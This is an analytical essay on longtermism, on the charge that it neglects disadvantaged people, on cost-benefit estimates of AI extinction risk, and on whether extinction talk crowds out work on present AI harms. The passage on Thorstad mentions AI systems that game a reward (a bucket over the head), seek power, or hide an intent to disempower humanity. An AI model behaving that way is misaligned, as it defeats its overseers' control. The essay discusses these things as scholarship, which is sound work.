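Suppose people propose 1,000 atrocities for the greater good, only one of which would work, and a careful adviser judges each proposal correctly 95 per cent of the time. The adviser will probably approve the one that would work, but will also approve about 50 of the 999 that wouldn't. So a proposal the adviser approves has only about a 2 per cent chance of working.

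Yet with astronomical stakes, that can be enough. If each of the 51 approved plans kills a million people and the one success is worth 100 million lives, the gain is almost twice the loss. The reply works only if failed atrocities also damage the future, which they surely can by causing wars or bringing tyrants to power. If each of the 50 failures raised the risk of extinction by one in 10 billion, each would cost another million expected lives, and the net gain would disappear.

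So a longtermist who considers the future costs of violence has a strong reason to reject it. But a rule against atrocities shouldn't depend on a calculation with disputed assumptions. Small changes to made-up numbers reversed the answer, and other calculations of this kind are no more stable. The blogger Vaden Masrani complains that people can fiddle with the numbers and use longtermist reasoning to end funding for any charitable cause. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the worry that their figures are arbitrary. They calculate that if we expect 10¹⁴ future people, the risk from AI is 0.001 per cent, and a billion dollars reduces that risk by 0.001 per cent of itself, then spending on AI safety would save only 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bed nets do. They call those assumptions unreasonable but admit that the issue is contentious.

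### Neglect without violating anyone's rights

Side constraints give much less protection to people who go without help than to people who would be attacked. A donor who funds AI research instead of flood shelters in Bangladesh doesn't kill anyone or break a promise. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, their second argument applies when some actions have much better effects than all the others, require comparatively little sacrifice from us, and violate no serious moral constraint. The argument doesn't justify killing people for the sake of the future, but it applies fully to the choice between AI research and flood shelters, because these conditions are easiest to meet in charitable giving.

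Climate change is partly an exception, because rich countries caused much of it. If a country's emissions put a farmer's land under water, the country has harmed the farmer, and it plausibly violates a constraint if it keeps emitting without compensating them. This gives emitters a duty to cut emissions and pay for the damage, whatever happens in the far future. The constraint gives less protection to someone facing an earthquake or a disease that nobody caused.

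How bad the neglect would be depends on how much money longtermist projects could use well. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal view, on which a small set of projects to reduce existential risk deserves more funding than it now gets. On the expansive view, effects on the far future would still determine the best option in nearly every choice, even after society had invested vast sums in improving it. They don't reach a firm conclusion about which view is more plausible. If the minimal view is right, society could fully fund the best projects and have nearly all its money left for other things, including flood shelters. On the expansive view, longtermist projects might always take priority over the shelters.

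Some ways of reducing the risk of extinction would do nothing for the poor. A participant in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the example of very rich people, nearly all of them white, who save the species by building enough sustainable bunkers for themselves while everyone outside dies.

### Whose trade-off is it?

That discussion followed *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition* (2021), in which David Manheim, an effective altruist, conceded that some attacks on longtermism had merit. He called the claim that transhumanism is the same as eugenics "farcical", but thought it more reasonable to worry that some proposed ways of making the world safer would worsen inequality.

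In the comments, Manheim imagined a policy that was certain to speed up growth in the West at the expense of the world's poor, and would slightly reduce the risk of extinction a century from now. He said he would probably accept that trade-off if it were up to him, but "I shouldn't decide for them". He added that if most of humanity disagrees with utilitarian views about saving the future, longtermists should be very wary of acting alone.

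Manheim's point is about who has the authority to choose, which makes it different from a side constraint. Someone could be right that the trade-off is worth making and still have no authority to impose it on the people it would harm.

Another participant, Halstead, found it strange to criticise longtermists for things they might do but haven't done. He said anyone who calls them racist should show that something they have done was bad for a particular group, and he couldn't think of an example. Manheim answered that longtermism is still mostly theory, so most of its implications are bound to be hypothetical. His one real example was that many effective altruists had moved their work and donations away from global poverty. Halstead replied that this is harm only if future people don't count, since ignoring extinction risk neglects the interests of future non-white people.

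Halstead is right that an accusation of racism needs evidence about conduct. But imaginary cases are a fair test of what a theory permits, and philosophers use them on other theories too. His reply about donations also relies on the premise that people who may never exist count as much as people alive now, which many of those who would lose under the trade-off don't accept.

Halstead also objected that if effective altruists had to follow majority opinion, they couldn't do anything distinctive, and that in 1500 most people accepted slavery. This is a good argument against giving the majority a veto over moral campaigns but a poor one against Manheim, because abolitionists were trying to stop others from imposing sacrifices on the enslaved, while the policy Manheim imagined would impose a sacrifice on the poor. Longtermists can fairly claim to speak up for future people, who can't give their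 own opinion. That entitles longtermists to argue for such a policy in public and try to persuade the people who would make the sacrifice, which is roughly what Manheim was asking for.

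## Whether concern about AI extinction depends on longtermism

Someone who rejects longtermism entirely can still fear that an AI will kill them. The argument for worrying on behalf of people now alive has three premises: it would be terrible if they all died, AI has a real chance of killing them, and people can reduce that chance without sacrificing too much. If the chance is 1 per cent, the expected number of deaths among the roughly 8 billion people now alive, not counting anyone yet to be born, is 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million, roughly the death toll of the Second World War.

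A flaw in longtermism therefore carries over to this argument only if it lies in something they share. Both rely on an estimate of the risk, but this argument doesn't depend on the value of merely possible people or on Bostrom's figures for how many of them there could be.

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks even a small risk of extinction from AI is enough to justify concern. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept for the whole species. For 8 billion people, a one-in-10-million risk of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths. But passengers accept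 the risk of flying because they want to get somewhere, and Price's limit leaves out what people would lose by doing without advanced AI.

### What ordinary government accounting implies

Shulman and Thornley do weigh costs against benefits in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Both have worked with organisations close to longtermism, Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy and Thornley at the Global Priorities Institute. But they use a method that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one expected life, and the government values a "statistical life" at that amount.

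They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for the next century are 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give at least 17 per cent a century, or about 1.85 per cent a decade. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. A set of measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
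2. These measures would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. The cut therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it by 7 per cent a year leaves $646 billion.

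The second step is the weakest. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, but both figures are judgements. The table shows how much the result depends on them. The third and fourth rows apply Shulman and Thornley's formula to less favourable assumptions than theirs.

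| Assumptions | Value to Americans | Worth $400 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $646 billion | Yes |
| As above, counting only Americans now alive | $517 billion | Yes |
| Risk falls by only 0.01 points | $65 billion | No |
| Americans are half as likely to die as assumed | $323 billion | No |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life, 3 per cent discount | About $8 trillion | Yes |

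Of the roughly $320 billion in spending that Shulman and Thornley itemise, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and nearly all the rest is for pandemics. At the same exchange rate between money and risk, $10 billion for AI would be worth spending if it cut the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate implies an AI risk of roughly 1 per cent a decade, so the spending would need to remove only about one part in 650 of that risk.

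In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones makes the calculation for AI alone. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent. He then runs 10 million simulations of what he calls a selfish case, which gives no weight to future generations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 per cent and varying how well spending reduces it. The best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP a year, but it is zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk is too low or spending does too little to reduce it. Counting one future generation, the same size as the present one, raises the average to 18.4 per cent.

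These methods are less egalitarian than longtermism. Shulman and Thornley's main figures count only American lives and value them by what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death, though Shulman and Thornley say that saving other people matters morally. By the same method, the government of a poor country would put a much lower value on protecting its citizens. This makes little practical difference to extinction, since nobody could save Americans from a hostile superintelligence without also saving Malawians. But critics who dislike Beckstead's ranking of rich and poor countries will not find these methods any fairer.

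### Where the two cases part

A longtermist would spend far more. Suppose another $1 billion would reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, the reduction in Bostrom's calculation. If we count only people now alive, that is $12.5 million per expected life saved, slightly too expensive even for a government that valued the life of each person on Earth at $11.8 million. For a longtermist who accepts Bostrom's figures, it is $10 per expected life saved.

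Shulman and Thornley say that a government guided by the longtermist argument might cut pensions, medical care and parks, pay researchers to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, and maintain underground colonies whose residents could never leave. They think voters would remove such a government, and that the extra spending would achieve little because the cheapest measures provide most of the reduction in risk. If two measures would each halve a 1 per cent risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter.

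They therefore want longtermists to commit, in private as well as in public, to asking governments to spend no more than citizens are willing to pay, including what citizens will pay out of concern for the future. At $5 a year each, Americans would provide $1.65 billion a year for refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. If longtermists keep the commitment, it partly addresses Manheim's worry about who has the authority to impose sacrifices.

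Counting only living people can also favour building superintelligence soon. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

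That model compares building AI now with never building it. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time, he often finds that people should wait, but usually for less than ten years. The answer also depends on how averse people are to risk, and he concedes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying instantly. Jones has asked what chance of extinction people should accept for economic growth of 10 per cent a year. His answer falls from 33 per cent to 2 per cent or less as people become more averse to risk. If AI also halves death rates, the answer rises to 25 per cent even for quite cautious people.

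Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds Bostrom's position abhorrent. He too is thinking of living people, including himself. He is 58 and doubts that AI developers will let him reach 65. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that counting only existing people is not the view he would endorse all things considered. So someone who gives up longtermism still has reason to fear AI, but has a weaker case for a very long pause. A longtermist can regard fifty years of delay as a minor loss if it avoids extinction, but many people alive today would die before the pause ended.

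### How much depends on the probability

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Such figures are sensitive to wording. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that small changes altered the answers to an earlier survey by an implausible amount.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes one of the main arguments behind these estimates. The argument is that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with almost any goal will seek it and end up disempowering humanity. Thorstad replies that agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity, proponents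 have to show that the systems would want power enough to sacrifice everything else, and he thinks nobody has shown this.

Thorstad accepts that systems sometimes learn the wrong goal. In one experiment, a system that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head. But he thinks that such examples come from very simple systems and that language models understand much better what people want. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since a chatbot's description of what it would do may not match what an AI agent does. Thorstad also notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have good reason to hide it.

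The danger can be large even if an argument for it is incomplete, and there are other ways AI could lead to disaster. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which people use AI to make biological weapons, which doesn't require the AI to want anything.

Thorstad thinks the argument about extinction must be strong enough to justify so much political attention. Price puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring it would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously. Which of them is right depends on what a government proposes to do. Research and testing cost little, so a modest chance of disaster is enough to justify them. A worldwide ban, or a large cut to the health budget, needs much better evidence.

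Doubts about AI risk also weaken the longtermist case for putting AI first. If the true risk were 0.1 per cent a century instead of Ord's 10 per cent, a longtermist who accepted his other estimates would put pandemics first. Thorstad adds that because longtermists rely heavily on AI as the leading existential risk, such doubts may weaken longtermism too and make poverty, health and climate change more attractive causes by comparison.

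But as the estimated risk falls, the case based on living people fails before the longtermist one. In Jones's model, if the one-time risk is 0.1 per cent and everything else stays at his central values, it is best to spend nothing on reducing it. A longtermist can multiply the same risk by 10¹⁶ future lives and get an expected loss of 10¹³ lives. Leaving out future people makes the argument acceptable to many more people, but also easier to refute with evidence.

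### Who would suffer in a catastrophe

Human extinction would kill disadvantaged people along with everyone else, and lesser catastrophes usually kill more of them than of better-off people. A cyclone killed about 140,000 people in Bangladesh in 1991, while Hurricane Andrew, a storm of similar strength, killed 65 in the United States and the Bahamas the next year. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman's own estimate is lower but still in the billions. People who spend most of their income on food would probably starve first.

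All this is a reason to prevent such disasters, but it also undermines the assumption that everyone is equally likely to die. As the table shows, if Americans were half as likely to die as Shulman and Thornley assume, the cautious version of their calculation would fail. A rich government that counts only its own citizens will pay less to prevent disasters that are more likely to spare the rich.

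Even so, people who count only the living give more weight than longtermists do to disasters that some people survive. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 per cent, but the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1 per cent. Shulman and Thornley expect that a strong longtermist with a fixed budget would move some money from nuclear dangers to AI and pandemics. Someone who only wants to prevent deaths has less reason to move that money.

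Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable, because they have less time to wait or less to lose. This assumes that they would get the medicine that superintelligence made possible. At the end of 2021, a year after Covid-19 vaccination began, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Critics can accept that extinction would kill everyone and still ask who chose it as the catastrophe that matters most. A billionaire has little to fear from malaria and can move away from a flood, but can't escape a hostile superintelligence. That may help explain why extinction attracts so much attention, and it fits Wynter's point about whose wellbeing is treated as humanity's. In the British magazine Prospect, the linguist Emily Bender objects to "how expertise is being constructed" in news about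 AI. The magazine adds that journalists believe people in the industry, whether those people are boasting about AI or warning about it, and ignore other critics or treat them as mere sceptics.

Swoboda and colleagues reply to a similar complaint, that technology executives dominate the discussion, by pointing out that academics, politicians and members of civil society also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. This shows that the concern isn't confined to executives, but not that the people most exposed to other disasters had much say.

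Some communities have already seen their societies destroyed. Within about sixty years of Columbus's arrival, killing, forced labour and disease had destroyed Taíno society on Hispaniola, although people of Taíno descent still live in the Caribbean. People with such a history can reasonably object when others call extinction the first real threat to humanity and treat that earlier loss as merely local. But they would lose as much as anyone if humanity died out, including what they have saved or rebuilt. Their objection is strongest in cases where AI dispossesses some peoples and leaves others in control, because a researcher who looks only for extinction would miss those cases.

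### Whose lives advocates appeal to

The best-known warnings of 2025 and 2026 are about the danger to people alive today. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect reports that Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10 per cent. Hinton told the BBC that this estimate was "not unreasonable". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

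The far future comes up more in philosophical work. Shulman and Thornley still want longtermists to argue openly for its importance, so that citizens become willing to pay for things like refuges. Bostrom writes that existential risk becomes a central concern once we count all possible future generations, but he leaves that analysis for later.

Part of the difference is timing, since anyone who expects disaster within ten years can make the case without appealing to the far future. A critic might say that longtermists have learned to hide their real reasons, citing Shulman and Thornley's advice that they use ordinary cost-benefit analysis when lobbying governments. But Shulman and Thornley published that advice, and one of their reasons for it was that people might otherwise fear that longtermists with power would go too far.

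## How the charge bears on AI priorities

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Within days Gebru, Bender and two colleagues, who had co-written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, published a reply. They objected that the letter focused on imaginary future machines and drew on longtermism, which they said ignores the harm AI systems do today. They named the exploitation of workers, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies, and asked for rules on transparency, accountability and labour practices.

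Their complaint is the effect claim applied to AI, and it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of disadvantaged people. They argue that talk of extinction takes attention, money and regulation away from people whom AI already harms. They also argue that it helps companies avoid blame, because if the real danger is a future machine with its own aims, nobody at the company has done anything wrong yet.

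Critics often quote Tegmark and Hinton, who both ranked extinction above AI's other harms when asked about present ones. According to *Whose Safety?*, Tegmark's interviewer had asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, and Rolling Stone had asked Hinton about the risks described in "Stochastic Parrots", the paper over which Gebru lost her job at Google. But the interviews don't show whether concern about extinction also displaces present harms in budgets or laws.

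*Beyond the robot apocalypse*, by the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, describes how concern about extinction might displace concern about present harms: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" Prospect quotes the science policy researcher Jack Stilgoe as warning that if we build regulation around "a future fantasy" we "lose sight of where the real power lies". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes the charge from the perspective of the global South, accusing wealthy countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It adds that the usual list of immediate harms doesn't adequately describe what AI does to poorer countries.

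### The distraction argument, step by step

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from newspapers, blogs and interviews:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
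2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT led to both the investment and the fear of existential risk, and they find no evidence that the fear led to the investment. This is convincing for the boom after 2022 but less so for earlier years, since Tallinn helped to fund DeepMind and Altman has credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

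Executives are prominent in AI policy, probably because of their wealth and position rather than what they say. Tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in policy, though they usually played dangers down.

Swoboda and colleagues offer two examples from 2024 that bear on how companies frame the debate. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about risks, which suggests that the company prefers silence about every kind of harm. These are only anecdotes, and the Gemini case mainly shows that a company acts quickly on a present harm when it becomes a public embarrassment. The patients whom the hospital algorithm passed over couldn't embarrass anyone, because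 they didn't know they had been passed over.

The evidence on laws is the most out of date. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Since then Trump has revoked Biden's order, and California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models. Politicians are now writing laws about future dangers, so this part of the first premise is truer than it was. But that doesn't show that they would otherwise have written laws about discrimination.

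The second premise assumes that any attention or resources one cause gains are lost to another. Swoboda and colleagues deny that this is always so, citing search trends and continued funding for AI ethics organisations. They accept some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present harms might prioritise cleaning biased material out of training data, while someone worried about extinction might see no use in it. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the conclusion, but their arguments don't depend on trusting the institute.

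Whether a gain for one cause is a loss for another depends on the resource. A person can worry about two things at once, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice, and a parliamentary committee has limited time. We can therefore infer little about what happens to grants or laws from evidence of what worries the public.

### What people worry about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect participants'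 answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how big their impact would be. If extinction talk distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about extinction should rate those harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the difference.

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in Study 3 |
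|---|---|---|
| Capability, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Capability, scale of 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.14, not significant |
| Likelihood, scale of 1 to 10 | +0.36, not significant after correction (Study 2) | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact, scale of 1 to 10 | −0.42, just short of significance after correction (Study 2) | +0.11, not significant |

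The correction allows for the 69 hypotheses tested, since with so many, some results will look significant by luck. Only one of the seven differences is negative, but it is also the largest, and it points towards distraction. It didn't recur in the third and biggest study, whose figures imply that the true effect on perceived impact is between about −0.2 and +0.4. A drop of 0.2 on a ten-point scale would be very small.

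Reading about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But they still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing immediate harms.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a frightening headline makes people stop thinking about ordinary harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because participants read five headlines once. They could also give every danger a high score, while an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave something else off it. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

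Warnings of extinction may also not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They find that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction takes little public attention away from other concerns about AI. But most people can worry about their own jobs, relationships or mental health, and they may still overlook discrimination against a minority.

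### What researchers publish

*Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, provides the fullest evidence on research. It analyses 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The percentages for the last two rows below, and for ethics in 2020, are its counts divided by the number of papers accepted each year.

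| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 (0.24%) | 69 (0.34%) |
| Papers naming Black or African-diaspora communities | 7 (0.10%) | 24 (0.12%) |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers from the six years, eight mention race, and six of those mention it only as an attribute in a dataset. None mentions Black communities. About 11 per cent of safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

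These figures depend on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro deliberately used the narrow definition they find in company frameworks, which covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper on social bias in a language model counts as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem for advanced models. They acknowledge that this definition partly explains why race is absent from the safety research. So they also checked the vocabulary of each abstract, regardless of how they had classified the paper, and found that only 3 of the 254 papers focused on race describe racial harm in the language of safety.

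A language model sorted the papers using only their titles and abstracts, so it would miss a safety paper that tests its method on different dialects but reports the result only in the body. A second model from another company re-coded samples of the papers. The two models disagreed in 131 cases, and one author reviewed these and sided with the original label in 96. The models agreed closely on whether a paper names Black communities but, after allowing for chance, much less on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count. The totals are therefore less certain than the findings on race.

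The study shows that safety researchers leave race out of their work. They displace research on race only if there is less of it than there would have been otherwise, and that depends on what happened outside safety research. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, and papers focused on race slightly increased their share of all papers.

At the machine learning and language conferences alone, ethics fell to 4.2 per cent of papers in 2025, close to the six-year average of about 4.1 per cent implied by the study's totals. The fall looks more like displacement, but it can only have been from a peak in between. Ethics research might still have grown faster if safety research hadn't grown. A student who would have studied discrimination may instead have taken a job attacking chatbots to find their weaknesses, because those were the jobs available. Tracking individual researchers' topics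 over time would test this better than counting papers.

Fear of extinction does not explain all the growth in safety research, either. Seventy-two per cent of safety papers are about interpreting what happens inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. A company needs most of this work to sell a reliable product. Only 28 papers deal with controlling AI systems that may resist, detecting scheming, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. By this count, safety researchers publish little at these conferences on the catastrophes that the field's advocates warn about most.

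The omission of race matters even if nothing has been displaced, because safety measures can themselves cause racial harm. Several papers in the collection report that toxic-language filters and one method of training models to behave well work badly for racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers appeared as ethics research, so safety researchers may never read them.

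Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics at twelve conferences, then mapped who had co-written papers. By their count, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one field. A few people connect the two fields, with the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lying on 58 per cent of the shortest paths from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher.

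The divide is real but less stark than these numbers suggest. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the top 1 per cent of authors still lay on 53 per cent of the paths, so most of that concentration comes from the network's structure, not the divide. Judging by the keywords, about half of the authors in the network had written on both subjects. The 83.1 per cent is higher than the figure for either safety researchers (73.5) or ethics researchers (68.2), which suggests that it includes collaborations among those mixed authors. Co-authorship is also only one kind of contact, since people can read and use each other's work without writing together.

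How far safety has overtaken ethics also depends on how safety is defined. Roytburg and Miller include general work on robustness and explanation, and count almost equal numbers of pure safety papers (2,874) and pure ethics papers (2,959) for the whole period. Of the papers that appear in both studies and that Roytburg and Miller classify as safety, Silva and Oduro classify only about a quarter the same way.

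### Money and government

Critics claim that donors fund AI research instead of helping the global poor. They make a separate claim that AI safety takes money from AI ethics.

The best-known breakdown of effective altruist giving dates from 2021, when Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists had given about $420 million in 2019, with about 44 per cent going to global health and 10 per cent to risks from AI. Spending on AI risk has grown a great deal since then, so those shares are out of date. Giving to global health has also continued. Singer reports in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that donors have sent more than $2.6 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, which estimates that the money will save over 340,000 lives.

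That total is cumulative, so it can't show whether giving has slowed and doesn't by itself refute the claim. The trade-off is clearest where one donor pays for both causes. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It funds both malaria prevention and AI safety, so money it gives to one is not available for the other.

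The claim about AI ethics needs other evidence, because effective altruists never gave much to AI ethics. If talk of extinction drew money away from the field, that money probably came from governments, universities and companies that once funded work on fairness and later preferred safety. Nobody has shown this on a large scale, but at least one case is suggestive. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed the institute's work in the way critics had feared, although ministers cited national security and crime, not human extinction, as their reasons.

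In the United States, the main threat to work on discrimination has come from the Trump administration. In 2025 it promised to make companies with federal contracts match their language models to its views on diversity, transgender identity and climate change, according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026). Trump calls warnings about AI a "hoax", so concern about extinction can hardly explain his hostility to work on bias.

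Laws about extreme risks can still leave present harms uncovered. A rule that applies only to the largest models, or only once a model can do something dangerous, would not have covered the hospital algorithm, which was far too simple. Newsom gave a similar reason for his 2024 veto, saying that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive. Another law could close that gap, but legislators may be less willing to pass a second one.

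### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2023) described AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared commitments and methods and overlapping funding that has developed mostly outside universities. According to Silva and Oduro, Ahmed and colleagues also pointed out that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it. Silva and Oduro add Wynter's argument that the wellbeing of some people is treated as the wellbeing of everyone.

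Two years earlier, Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp had made a related criticism in *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the study of existential risk relied heavily on a "techno-utopian" approach, which combines transhumanism, longtermism and the view that we should maximise total wellbeing. Few people hold that combination of views, they argued, so it is a poor basis for decisions made in the name of humanity. They wanted researchers to study how humanity might go extinct separately from which future would be best, and to open the field to more points of view and democratic control.

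Their proposal answers part of the eugenics charge. A researcher who estimates the chance of an engineered pandemic doesn't need to say what sort of descendants humanity should have, and keeping the two subjects apart would give one group's idea of a better human less influence. The proposal would not by itself protect minorities, since a majority can overlook them as easily as a panel of experts can. Protecting them takes more specific measures, such as seats for the people most exposed to a harm, or rights that no vote can remove.

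AI companies make many of these decisions. Their safety frameworks list dangerous capabilities and set out what the company must do if a model reaches them. Most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks, and loss of control. Silva and Oduro found that most have no threshold for discrimination, such as when a model performs much worse for Black users in hiring or housing. They mention two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a mandatory review by an ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

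Companies can fairly say that a framework for catastrophes isn't their only policy, and that anti-discrimination law applies to them anyway. Capability thresholds also suit some harms better than others. A company can test before release whether a model can give useful help with a biological weapon, but there is no similar threshold for discrimination, because even a very crude system can discriminate.

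But a company could use a different trigger, such as a gap in error rates between groups. It matters whether the framework covers discrimination, because companies often use that document to commit to holding a model back. A harm covered only by some other policy may lead to a report without delaying anything. NVIDIA's mandatory review shows that one document can cover both kinds of danger, though not how strictly the company applies it.

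### Joining the two agendas

Roytburg and Miller make three proposals for how AI safety and AI ethics could work together. The two fields could share tests, such as one that a model passes only if it resists attempts to make it misbehave and also treats groups fairly. They could share conferences, with mixed review panels and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. And they could borrow each other's methods. Safety researchers' tools for looking inside a model could help auditors find out why it discriminates, and ethics researchers know how to involve the public in deciding which values a model should follow.

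*Views on AI aren't binary* lists several points that both groups already accept, including that technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously and that governments need strong ways to regulate them. An outside auditor with access to a model before release could test in the same inspection whether it gives help with weapons and whether it shows racial bias.

Joining the fields also has risks. Silva and Oduro worry that readers will use their findings to justify absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms". About 94 per cent of safety papers rely on automated measurements and around 1 per cent study people, so research on race could lose the interviews, audits and studies of deployed systems that make it informative. Engineers complain that they can't build "justice" into a model unless someone says what to measure. Both concerns are reasonable, and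 a shared test would satisfy the engineers more easily than the people who study institutions.

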